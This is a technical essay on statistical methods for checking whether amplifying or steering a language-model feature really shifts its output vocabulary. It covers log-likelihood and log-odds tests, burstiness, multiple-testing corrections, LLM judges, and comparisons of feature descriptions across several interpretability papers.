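A better approach is to compare each word's change in count with the chance variation expected at that word's frequency. Standard tests do this by assuming that counts roughly follow a bell curve, but that assumption fails for rare words. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) gives the example of a word expected 0.01 times in 100 words. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 1%, but the bell curve puts it below 1 in $10^{22}$, so a single appearance looks like overwhelming evidence of a real shift. This error matters because words with a frequency below 1 in 50,000 make up 20–30% of typical newswire text.

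Dunning's alternative is a log-likelihood statistic. It compares how well two explanations fit the counts: that the word has one rate in both texts, or that it has a separate rate in each. Write the log-likelihood of $k$ uses in $n$ words at rate $p$ as

$$\log L(p, k, n) = k \log p + (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

With $p_1 = y_1/n_1$, $p_0 = y_0/n_0$ and the pooled rate $p = (y_1+y_0)/(n_1+n_0)$, the statistic is

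$$G^2 = 2\big[\log L(p_1,y_1,n_1) + \log L(p_0,y_0,n_0) - \log L(p,y_1,n_1) - \log L(p,y_0,n_0)\big]$$

If the true rates are equal, $G^2$ exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Dunning used $G^2$, the log-likelihood statistic, to find pairs of words that occur together unusually often in 31,777 words of Swiss banking text. Most of the pairs ranked highest by the usual chi-squared test had occurred only once. The pair ranked highest by $G^2$ was "the swiss", which had occurred 110 times.

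$G^2$ measures the strength of the evidence for a change, but is a poor measure of its size. Doubling all the counts doubles $G^2$ but leaves the ratio unchanged, so with enough text even a trivial change will have a high $G^2$. It is also positive whether the word became more or less frequent, so researchers have to check the direction separately.

Monroe and colleagues start from the log of the odds ratio, which does have a direction, and add what they call an informative Dirichlet prior. In effect, this adds the same imaginary passage of $a_0$ words to both texts, made up of words in the proportions found in some larger reference text. If word $w$ has a share $q_w$ of the reference text, it gains $a_w = a_0 q_w$ imaginary uses in each condition. The estimated shift is

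$$\hat\delta_w = \log\frac{y_1 + a_w}{n_1 + a_0 - y_1 - a_w} - \log\frac{y_0 + a_w}{n_0 + a_0 - y_0 - a_w}$$

and its variance is approximately

$$\sigma^2(\hat\delta_w) \approx \frac{1}{y_1 + a_w} + \frac{1}{y_0 + a_w}$$

Researchers rank words by the z-score, $\hat\delta_w / \sigma(\hat\delta_w)$. Dividing by the standard error shrinks the scores of rare words, whose small counts make the variance large. The prior pulls estimates towards zero, most strongly for words whose imaginary count is large compared with their real one. When Monroe and colleagues added the prior, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped off the list of the 20 most Republican words, and their replacements included "infant", "brutal" and "brain".

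For an amplification test, a large separate sample of the model's ordinary output could serve as the reference text. The analyst has to judge how large to make $a_0$, because the prior has little effect if it is too small and can hide a real shift if it is too large.

### A word that spreads and a word that loops

Suppose researchers give a model 50 prompts and collect one ordinary and one amplified completion for each, all 200 words long. That gives 10,000 words per condition. Word A appears 20 times in the ordinary completions and 60 times in the amplified ones. The 20 uses are spread over 18 completions and the 60 over 38, with no more than three in any one completion. Word B goes from 2 uses to 60, but 58 of the 60 are in one completion that got stuck repeating itself.

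The log-odds score in the table uses an $a_0$ of 1,000, and each word's share of the reference text equals its rate in the ordinary output. This gives imaginary counts of 2 for word A and 0.2 for word B.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses, ordinary to amplified | 20 to 60 | 2 to 60 |
| Difference per 1,000 words | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Frequency ratio | 3 | 30 |
| Dunning's $G^2$ | 21.0 | 68.4 |
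| Log-odds z-score with prior | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Completions containing the word | 18 to 38 | 2 to 3 |
| $G^2$ computed on completions | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| 95% range for the rise, resampling prompts | 25 to 55 | −3 to 176 |

Every statistic based on the total number of uses ranks word B first, including the two that allow for chance. They treat each word of text as an independent draw, so the 60 uses of word B count as 60 pieces of evidence. But 58 of those uses come from a single loop that the model fell into.

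Dunning acknowledged that words in a text are not independent and that changes of topic affect how often they occur, but argued that the dependence falls off quickly with distance. That may be a fair approximation for a financial report, but it fails badly when text loops, because each repetition makes the next more likely. Ordinary text is also somewhat *bursty*, meaning that uses of a word come in clumps. The word "bridge" will appear several times in a reply about a bridge and probably not at all in one about soup.

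The simplest remedy is to count the completions that contain the word at least once. By that measure, word A rises from 36% of completions to 76%, while word B rises from 4% to 6%, which is one extra completion. However, this method misses extra uses within a completion. If amplification took "bridge" from one use in every reply to five, the count would stay at 50 out of 50.

Resampling by prompt avoids that problem. A computer draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and takes both completions for each prompt drawn. It calculates the rise in the word's count and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how much the finding depends on which prompts were in the test. For word A, the rise is between about 25 and 55 uses in 95% of samples, if its counts in the two conditions are unrelated from prompt to prompt. For word B, the rise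 depends on how often the looping prompt is drawn. About 36% of samples don't include it, and their rise is close to zero. Others include it three times and show a rise of around 174.

The loop might still be an effect of amplification. One loop in 50 completions is weak evidence of that, though, and even weaker evidence that the feature has anything to do with word B, since a loop can catch any word. (A fall in the variety of words is a separate warning that the text is breaking down.)

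If each prompt has several completions, researchers should still resample whole prompts, because completions of the same prompt share a topic. Simons similarly calculated his margins of error with the run as the unit, because GPT-5 produced five interpretations in each run.

A test with few prompts can therefore provide only limited evidence, however many words the model writes. If amplification has no effect, swapping the labels "ordinary" and "amplified" within any prompt makes no difference. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used six prompts for steering, which gives $2^6 = 64$ ways to assign the labels. Even if a word became more frequent on all six prompts, its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if amplification did nothing) would be 2/64, or 3.1%, because reversing every label would give an equally extreme result.

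Another safeguard is to require a word to stand out in two separate sets of text. In the study of model-written advice, the researchers calculated a log-odds z-score for each word on two benchmarks, one of text-based science tasks and one of web-browsing tasks, and ranked the word by the lower score. "Fails" scored 48.9 on the science tasks but 14.7 on the web tasks, so its ranking used 14.7. In an amplification test, researchers could split the prompts into two halves and rank each word by its lower score. Word B would score highly in the half with the loop but near zero in the other, so it would rank low.

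### Fixed lists and open searches

Researchers usually test every word in the output to find which ones became more frequent, and some will pass the test by chance. If 20,000 words of text contain 3,000 different words, testing each at the 5% level could produce around 150 false positives even if amplification did nothing.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 3,000 words, each p-value must be below 0.0000167, which raises the $G^2$ threshold from 3.84 to about 18.5. Word A still passes with 21.0, but so does word B with 68.4, because the correction doesn't account for burstiness. Any correction works properly only if the p-values come from a method that accounts for the grouping of words into texts.

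The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the expected share of false alarms among the words declared to have changed. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position $i$, that is no larger than $0.05 \times i/m$. The word with that p-value and all the words before it are declared to have changed. With 78 words, the threshold is about 0.0006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0045 for the seventh.

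Simons applied this procedure in the lexical echo study, recording whether each of 78 words and stems from the two versions of the example paragraph occurred in each of 450 interpretations. Under the version that mentioned enrolling rival audiences, seven of its own items passed, with increases ranging from 18.0 points for "enrol" to 4.7 for "rewrit". The other version described less plausible reasons for the footnote, such as strengthening social ties or guiding student readers. Under that version, "social" and "reader" each rose by 6.7 points and "audience" by 8.0, but none of the three passed.

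A rise of 4.7 points passed and one of 8.0 did not, because the test depends on more than the size of the rise. Each version of the paragraph applied to 150 interpretations, so the rises correspond to 7 and 12 extra texts. Seven extra texts are stronger evidence for a word that is otherwise very rare than twelve are for one that is already common. The result also depends on the other words tested, because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold loosens when many items show clear changes. The first version produced several such changes, so a given p-value could pass there and fail under the second. The items that failed may still have really risen, but the study could not reliably distinguish their rises from chance.

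Choosing which words to count in advance reduces the number of tests. For a supposed translation feature, researchers might list ten words they expect to rise before they generate any text. Each word then needs a p-value below 0.005 under a Bonferroni correction, but if they test only the total for all ten, they need no correction. A fixed list also makes it clear when their prediction has failed. However, researchers will miss any word they didn't think to list, and the unexpected words may be the ones that show the feature's label is wrong. To get some of the benefits of both approaches, they can search the whole vocabulary on half the prompts and then test the words they find on the other half.

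Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, used the same two markers, code and punctuation, for thousands of features. They had found that some autoencoder features in the model Gemma 2 2B mainly affect later tokens and have little effect on the next one. The labels of the most extreme such features often concerned programming or formal structure. If those labels were right, steering with the features should produce more code and punctuation. For each feature, they generated 64 samples of 20 tokens with no prompt, at a temperature of 1, adding ten times the feature's direction at every token. They then counted the punctuation marks and used a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each sample was code.

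Features with mostly delayed effects did produce more code and punctuation than average. Features that mainly affect the next token did not, although many of their labels also mentioned code.

With 64 samples of 20 tokens, each feature had 1,280 tokens of output. That is far too little for an open search, since a word with a rate of 0.1% would appear about once. It is enough to count punctuation, which is common, and to judge whether each sample is code. A sample that loops on brackets can raise the average punctuation count, though the short samples limit this effect. Loops affect the code measure less because each sample can count as code only once. The comparison was between groups of features, so it supports the labels of a group on average and is much weaker evidence about any single feature.

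Researchers can check the whole procedure by running it on two batches of ordinary output, where it should find almost nothing. Monroe and colleagues did a similar check on Senate speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no difference between the parties. With a version of their method designed to set unclear differences to exactly zero, only a handful of words still showed a difference, and those differences were very small.

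### What a word cloud leaves out

Some studies present a lexical shift as a word cloud. Shi and colleagues drew word clouds for their task features, sizing each word by its change in frequency. Readers can quickly see from such a cloud whether the words that became more frequent have an obvious theme.

The sizes of the words in a word cloud depend heavily on the choice of statistic. Word B from the example above would be about one and a half times as large as word A if the words were sized by difference, and ten times as large if they were sized by ratio. Neither cloud would show that word B started with two uses, that its rise could easily be zero with different prompts, or that nearly all its uses came from one completion.

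A word cloud of increases also leaves out the words that became less frequent. Every rise in relative frequency comes with falls elsewhere, and those falls can change the interpretation. If "english" and "chinese" rose while ordinary words from the translated text fell, the model may have been writing about translation instead of translating.

Monroe and colleagues plotted every word as a point, with its score on one axis and its total frequency on the other, and greyed out words with z-scores between −1.96 and 1.96. Their plots show which words rose, which fell, and whether the top-ranked words are all very common or all very rare. For amplified text, a table can also include the number of completions containing each word and a range from resampling the prompts.

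## Do more words about a concept mean that the model is expressing it?

The word clouds for translation, summarisation and mathematics come from a paper by Shi and colleagues about choosing training data. They wanted to find the features a model relies on for a task, then fine-tune the model on the examples that activate those features most. Near the end of the paper, they drew the clouds to check whether these features had a sensible meaning.

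To find each feature, they first kept the features that were active on most examples of a task, then chose the one that most improved the model's score when they doubled its activation. In the first step they looked only at the colon token at the end of the prompt, and very few features passed. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of their three models, fewer than one feature in a thousand passed for any task.

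In Gemma-2-2B, the winning maths feature raised accuracy by 12 points. The winning translation feature added 1.12 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The winning summarisation feature added 0.025 on ROUGE-1, which compares the individual words of a summary with those of a reference summary. The words that stood out in the word clouds were "english" and "chinese" for translation, "summary" and "topic" for summarisation, and "answer" and "final" for maths.

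They call this evidence qualitative and write only that it "appears consistent with" their other results. The evidence could hardly support a stronger claim, because the paper gives no counts for the word clouds, no measure of chance variation and no comparison with another direction. It also doesn't name the model that wrote the text. Still, chance would be unlikely to produce words that fit three tasks so neatly. If the rises are real, the model may have been expressing the concept in each label or only mentioning it.

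### Naming a task and doing it

A person who keeps saying "honestly" may still be lying, and the translation cloud raises a similar doubt. Shi and colleagues had the model translate English sentences into Chinese. A correct reply needs only the Chinese sentence, which contains neither "english" nor "chinese". Those words appear when the model introduces its translation ("Here is the Chinese translation") or gives it a heading. The summarisation prompt asks for one sentence about a dialogue. A good summary of a conversation about a missed flight will contain "flight" but doesn't need "summary" or "topic".

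The words in these two clouds therefore name the task, and a model could do either task perfectly without them. The amplified model's translation score went up, so if the clouds come from replies like the ones that were scored, the model probably still translated and added the extra words around the translation.

The prompts already contain much of this vocabulary. The maths prompt asks for a "final answer", the translation prompt names the target language, and the summarisation prompt includes both "summarize" and "Summarization". A feature that made the model restate its instructions before starting any task could produce something like all three word clouds.

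The winning translation feature in Gemma-2-2B, number 892 in layer 11, also came fifth when Shi and colleagues searched for maths features using a dataset called MATH-500. To rank that high, it must have been active on most of the maths prompts, which contain nothing to translate, and amplifying it must have improved the model's maths. It may stand for something broader than translation, such as starting whatever task the user has set. Amplifying a feature like that on translation prompts could easily raise the counts of "english" and "chinese".

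Amplifying each feature on every set of prompts would help to settle this. If feature 892 encodes translation, amplifying it on maths prompts should still produce words about languages. If it produces "answer" and "final" instead, the words in the translation cloud came from the prompts and the label is wrong.

The summarisation word cloud has a different weakness. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the feature selected for summarisation is in the last layer, so amplifying it mostly makes the tokens closest to its own vector more likely. "Summary" may be one of those tokens. If so, the cloud would show that the feature promotes the word but provide little evidence about whether it helps the model condense a text.

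### Finished solutions

"Answer" and "final" could also appear more often because the model finishes more of its solutions. A model that works through a problem step by step usually states its final answer at the end, which it reaches only if it finishes. A feature that made the model finish more often would raise the counts of both words, and would also raise accuracy, since an unfinished solution seldom gets any credit.

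As a hypothetical example, suppose a model finishes 70% of its solutions and gets 60% of the finished ones right, for an accuracy of 42%. If amplifying a feature makes it finish 90%, with the same 60% of those right, its accuracy rises to 54%. That 12-point gain is as large as the one Shi and colleagues measured, but the model is no better at mathematics. Sentences announcing a final answer also become 29% more common, because the model finishes more of its solutions.

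The way they selected the feature makes this explanation more likely. They tried every candidate and kept the one that raised the score most, so if finishing was a common problem for the model, the search would tend to find a feature that fixed it. The words would then be a result of the selection and add little independent evidence. This objection is weaker for the translation feature, because COMET doesn't reward the word "chinese", and a heading above a translation is more likely to lower the score than raise it.

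To test whether the feature just makes the model more likely to finish its solutions, researchers could compare accuracy only among solutions that reach an answer. They could also look for words used in the working, such as "multiply" or "remainder", which a feature that only affects finishing wouldn't be expected to promote.

The 12-point gain is a little inflated, because the best of many candidates on a small validation set will owe something to luck, and the reported share of features that passed the first step implies about 440 candidates. The paper's stronger evidence comes from using the feature to choose training data, which doesn't depend on vocabulary. Shi and colleagues ranked a pool of training problems by how strongly each one activated the feature, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the top half, and reached 37.8% on a separate maths test. Fine-tuning on a random half gave 29.2%, and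 on the whole pool 32.2%. When they skipped the amplification step and ranked the problems by all the frequently active features, the result was 33.0%. The advantage over the whole pool was much smaller in the larger models, at 0.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for Qwen3-8B.

So the feature is related to success at maths problems, at least in the small model, but this doesn't establish what it encodes. Examples that activate a "finish and state the answer" feature might also be good training material for a model that often fails to finish.

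### A word count set against a judged score

Shi and colleagues did not separately measure whether the amplified text expressed the concept. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did, and they compared that measure with a word count.

They steered with difference-in-means vectors rather than autoencoder features. They chose an opposite for each of 1,036 concepts. For example, hiding an error is the opposite of admitting one. They had language models write pairs of short stories with the same characters and situation, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. Because the situation is the same in both, subtracting the average activations for one set of stories from those for the other should cancel much of what is unrelated to the concept.

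The researchers also used the stories to choose which words to count. For each of 20 concepts, they excluded 68 common English words and took the 20 remaining words whose presence in a story most strongly indicated that it was about the concept rather than its opposite. They then steered Qwen3-8B on eight prompts per concept, at several middle layers, and measured what share of the words in its replies came from this fixed list.

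A second model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it was still about the prompt, and whether it was fluent. The steering score combines the three ratings. In the table, strength is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream.

| Strength | Share of words from the list | Listed words in a 200-word reply | Mean steering score |
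|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87% | 3.7 | |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 4.5 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 5.7 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 8.0 | 1.35 |

The test clearly shows that the vectors promote the expected vocabulary. At the highest strength, the share rose for all 20 concepts and more than doubled on average. This is better evidence than a word cloud because the words came from elsewhere and the test could have failed for any of the concepts.

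But the share of listed words and the score rise together only at first. Between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, the word share rose by 1.16 points, its largest step, while the score rose by only 0.02. Across concepts, the rank correlation between the increase in listed words and the steering score was 0.36. (A rank correlation is 1 if the two measures put the concepts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that a rise in these words does not guarantee a better reply.

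That conclusion is sound, but it is narrower than "the words rose without the concept". The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$, for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

with $H = 0$ if any rating is zero. A reply that fully expresses the concept in clumsy English gets ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and scores 1.5. A fluent reply that only half expresses it gets 1, 2 and 2, and also scores 1.5. In the paper's larger steering experiments, the concept rating kept rising with strength while the other two fell. The flat score at the top of the table may therefore come from replies that expressed the concept more and more, in worse and worse prose. To test mention against expression, one would want the correlation with the concept rating alone.

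The correlation is also imprecise. With 20 concepts, a value of 0.36 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the link between words and score could be fairly strong, weak, or absent.

Repetition also makes both measures less reliable. When Qwen3-8B was steered towards a concept at a strength of 0.5 and at its best layer, 16.6% of its replies repeated more than 30% of their three-word sequences. Scherbakov and colleagues kept such replies in the evaluation and relied on the fluency rating to penalise them, but a word count includes no penalty for repetition.

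A separate experiment in the same paper steered Qwen3-8B with 20 vectors on prompts in seven languages, at strengths many times higher than those in the table. At the two highest settings, the judge gave credit for expression to only one concept, "uses first-person", and the replies had collapsed into the word "I" repeated. The judge and the word count agreed, and in a literal sense both were right, because a string of "I"s does use the first person. But when a concept consists of using certain words, mentioning it is the same as expressing it, so agreement between the two measures shows very little.

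### Concepts without words of their own

Word counts work better for some concepts than for others, and *From Stories to Features* offers a way to tell which. Scherbakov and colleagues built a simple scorer for each concept using only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, then tested it on English stories not used to build it. For the typical concept, the scorer ranked a story showing the concept above one showing the opposite 98.6% of the time. Removing 107 of the most common function words barely changed this result.

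In ordinary writing, then, most of these concepts do have characteristic words. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. But the scorer reached only 83.4% for truthfulness against lying and 71.9% for egoism against altruism. Liars and honest people talk about the same things in much the same terms. If amplifying a feature for lying worked, the model might produce false statements with no distinctive vocabulary, and a word count could miss the effect.

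Even in the cases where counting words works well, it can miss a concept that is present. About four in five of the stories about admitting an error don't use the word "sorry". Counting only that word would miss most of the admissions, so the researchers used 20 words per concept.

### Taking the words out

A vector may make certain words more frequent because it encodes little more than those words. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this on ten concepts. In the English stories, they replaced the 30 words most typical of each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", so "survival" might become "place". They then recomputed the vector from the altered stories and measured the cosine between the old and new vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

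Eight of the ten vectors barely changed direction, with cosines between 0.94 and 0.98. The exceptions were universalism, at 0.91, and "utilitarian push", at 0.78. Replacing 60 other words always gave cosines of at least 0.98. The distinctive words therefore contribute to the vectors, but only a little for most concepts.

This is good evidence that a vector for self-preservation is not just a vector for the word "survival". It doesn't show that the vectors are independent of vocabulary. The stories still contained all the typical words after the top 30, and a simple word-based scorer could probably still have told many of the altered stories apart. The model may also have guessed some of the missing words from context. The test also examines only how the vectors are derived, not how they affect the words the model writes. Steering with the recomputed vectors and counting the original words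 again would measure that effect. If "survival" still became more frequent, the model would have to be reaching it through the meaning of the other words.

Another finding in the same paper is a reason not to read too much into any particular list. For each concept, the researchers listed the 20 tokens its vector most directly promotes in each of three models. Two models' lists for the same concept typically shared about one token. The vector for speculation, for example, promotes "dream" and "idea" in Qwen3-8B, and "imagine" and "imagination" in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the mismatch comes from word fragments and tokens in other languages, but the overlap is still small when only English words are counted. Yet the pattern of which concepts resemble each other was very similar across the models.

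### Asking another model to judge

Researchers who don't trust a word count usually have a second language model read the text, as Scherbakov and colleagues did. In principle, this judge can recognise an apology that lacks the word "sorry". Its instructions strongly affect whether it also gives a high score to text that contains the word but doesn't apologise.

Under some judging instructions, a reply could score well by naming a concept without acting on it. For its concept rating, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tells the judge to decide whether the concept is present and to point out references to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) guards against the opposite error by telling the judge that a text may express a concept without the exact words of its label.

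Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, went further by instructing their judge, GPT-4o, not to reward steered text merely for containing the target word once, and to look for a real shift in meaning. They gave the judge the ordinary and the steered continuation of the same sentence. The steering vectors were meant to move a model from one word to a related one, for example from "treasury" to "bank". Each vector was the difference in means over many pairs of prompts in the style of a guessing game, where one list of clues (money, finance, teller, account) suggests "bank" and the other (money, finance, bonds, reserve) suggests "treasury".

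For comparison, Wang and colleagues made a cruder vector by subtracting the model's input vector for "treasury" from its input vector for "bank". They had the model complete a sentence about the government moving public reserves. Without steering, the reserves went to the treasury. With the clue-based vector they went to the "bank for safekeeping", and with the cruder vector to the "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". Both steered completions contain "bank" exactly once, so a word count would rate them equal, though the second has nothing to do with finance. In another example, the cruder vector was meant to turn a hospital into a clinic, but the model wrote "hospital, where the clinic staff attended to him".

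On sentences that called for the original word, the judge gave the clue-based vectors an average score of 0.66 out of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the crude vectors 0.21. These scores don't show how often the crude vectors produced the right word in the wrong sense and how often they didn't produce it at all. Reporting the word's frequency alongside the score would have distinguished the two failures with almost no extra work.

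Wang and colleagues also checked the judge against people. Three graduate students rated 200 continuations without knowing which system had written them, and the judge matched their majority view 87% of the time. For this comparison, the researchers combined "partial" and "clear" shifts and counted both as successes. A mixed continuation, which uses the right word in a muddled context, counts as "partial". The check therefore shows that the judge can usually tell some shift from none, but it did not test how well the judge tells a muddled shift from a clear one. Agreement was lowest for abstract targets such as "belief" and "ambiguity", where the raters themselves disagreed about whether a paraphrase should count.

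Judges can produce the same error as word counts. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the share of replies that the judge labelled evil rose, unexpectedly fell, and then rose again. They read the replies and found that the first rise came from text with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly labelled evil. They rewrote the judge's prompt and concluded that careful prompting remains essential.

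A judge also answers only the question it is given, so if asked whether a text is about weddings, it will not report that the text is full of proper nouns. An open search of the vocabulary could find them. Word counts can also detect changes too small to show up on a three-point scale. At a strength of 0.1, the replies in the *From Stories to Features* test contained less than one extra listed word per 200 words, which few readers would notice in any single reply.

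### Reading the text back through an autoencoder

An earlier approach also looks for unexpected effects, but it measures features instead of counting words. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma-2-2B with an autoencoder feature and collected 896 short completions. They passed the finished text back through the model and the autoencoder, averaged each feature's activation, and subtracted its average for ordinary text. This gave them a list of features that are more active in the steered text.

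The list for a wedding feature is reassuring. The two clearest rises were in a feature for wedding invitations and venues and in the wedding feature itself. Features for marriage, visits to family and famous couples also rose, but less clearly. A word count would have spread these rises over dozens of words, many of them too rare to show a clear increase.

The method can also show that a feature's effect differs from what activates it. One feature is active on the names of months, but steering with it made features for the digits of years more active. Chalnev and colleagues then found that it is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Another feature is active on the word "say", and steering with it made a feature for "hello" more active. They picked the month example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such differences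 are. A judge asked whether the text was about months might have reported a failure without explaining it. A word count would also have found the digits and the "hello", with less computation.

The feature list is noisy too. The top feature in the list for the month feature is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet its rise is more than three times the next largest. This is a familiar problem with sorting by difference. The method also depends on the autoencoder having a suitable feature with a correct label, even though the method is supposed to test labels.

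If the autoencoder's features respond mainly to particular words, then using them to measure a concept in text is another way of counting words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) suggests that this happens with candidate reasoning features, many of which responded to openings such as "Let's break down". The researchers tested 248 features that had seemed to depend on context rather than single tokens. They looked for non-reasoning text that used the phrases a feature responded to, and for reasoning that avoided them, and classed none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

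According to *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), amplifying a feature tied to single tokens mostly makes those tokens more common, and at high strengths it often leads to repetition. Amplifying features trained to stay active over a whole passage changed what the text was about. Whether more words about a concept mean that the model is expressing it may therefore depend on the kind of autoencoder the feature came from.

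*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) measures the problem with two controls. The first removes the verbal cues from a passage but keeps the reasoning, and checks whether a feature still detects that reasoning. The second keeps the cues but removes the reasoning, and checks that the feature does not activate. For backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of thought and tries another, features from two ordinary token-level autoencoders detected fewer than 5% of the passages without cues. An autoencoder trained on longer chunks of text detected 66%.

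Both controls would also work for amplified text. Researchers could delete the listed words from the amplified replies and have a judge rate the rest. If the rating stays high, the model was also expressing the concept in other ways. They could also insert the listed words into ordinary replies, at the rate found under amplification, and have the judge rate those. If the rating rises, the judge has been responding to the words themselves.

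## Do the texts that activate a feature predict the words it promotes?

Every feature has an input side, the texts that activate it, and an output side, the words it makes more likely. Checking a feature's label against the words that amplification promotes assumes that the two sides match. They often do, but an autoencoder's training doesn't require it.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the vocabulary of war when amplified. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics. A researcher who had only the label "business competition" would find "war" on the list of increased words and might decide the label was wrong.

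The results would probably also depend on how the researcher amplifies this feature. Doubling its activation should add "war" mainly near mentions of tariffs and takeovers, where the link to business is visible. Adding its direction while the model writes a soup recipe could produce war words in text that has nothing to do with business.

### An early test on neurons

Doubts about labels began with work on neurons, which are single entries in the model's lists of activations and a cruder unit than autoencoder features. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 explanations from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scoring.

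Even these explanations were poor guides to what activated the neurons. The neuron activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted its explanation, and only half of the words and phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

They then tested whether the model used each neuron for the concept in its explanation. For example, they could run the prompt "The year after 2000 is", record the values of neurons that supposedly represented numbers, and copy those values into a run of "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons represented the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens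 changed it far more often, so the model did use some neurons for these concepts, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them.

Huang and colleagues swapped values instead of amplifying them, and found no task where changing a single neuron was enough. Their figures don't apply to autoencoder features. But a model can encode information in a feature, as in a neuron, without using it in the way the label suggests.

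### Three ways to describe a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three methods of writing a description. In each, a language model writes the description, but it sees different evidence.

*MaxAct*, the standard labelling method, gives the language model the feature's top-activating texts, usually with a few passages from lower activation levels.

*VocabProj* uses the feature's decoder direction and no text at all. Researchers apply the model's final normalisation to the direction and multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

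$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_f)$$

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary, which estimates how strongly the feature promotes that token by the direct route. The language model then describes the feature from the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest.

*TokenChange* runs the model. Researchers take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and record every token's logit at every position. They clamp the feature to a high value, run the same passages again, and average the change over all $N$ positions:

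$$c_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell'_{w,i} - \ell_{w,i}\big)$$

The language model sees the 20 tokens with the largest average rises and the 20 with the largest falls.

TokenChange is closely related to counting words in amplified output. Unlike VocabProj, it includes the effects of later layers. But its passages are fixed, so there is no sampling noise, and generating a word once cannot make it more likely to be generated again. It also counts the full rise in a token's logit, even if the token remains far too unlikely to appear in the output.

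### Matching descriptions to amplified text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five.

To test the description against the feature's outputs, they amplified the feature and two randomly chosen features while the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They used four strengths per prompt, which gave 12 short texts for each feature. They set the strengths by how much amplification changed the model's next-token probabilities, so a feature with a weak effect was amplified more. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description,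 with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

The table shows the results for residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B. The last column gives an estimate of how often the judge recognised the right set, assuming it otherwise guessed at random.

| Source of the description | Judge picked the right set | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2% | 24% |
| VocabProj | 56.5% | 35% |
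| TokenChange | 54.9% | 32% |

Descriptions written from activating texts therefore helped the judge somewhat, but probably let it recognise only about a quarter of the features. The output-side methods did better on this test but worse on the input test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of MaxAct descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange.

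Combining the methods worked best. In Gemma-2, descriptions based on all three beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. This would be expected if the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes each contain information that the other lacks.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. The two alternative texts come from random features, so even a vague description can pass if those texts are obviously about something else. A failure could come from the description, the amplification or the judge. VocabProj and TokenChange may also have a built-in advantage, because the judge can match words in their descriptions to the same words in the text, even when nothing shows that the model is expressing a concept.

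### How often the two sides agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, such as business and war. In another 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. For example, one feature activated on notable places, organisations and events, but the tokens it promoted suggested self-reflection and purpose.

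This suggests that in a word count, the words that become more frequent would clearly fit the input label for about 41% of such features, or up to 64% if a broader theme also counts. A feature that combines two aspects would often look like a failure unless the researcher thought of the connection.

These figures probably overstate the agreement between inputs and outputs for features in general, because the comparison used descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test. Liu and colleagues also started from reliable interpretations of each side and found even less agreement.

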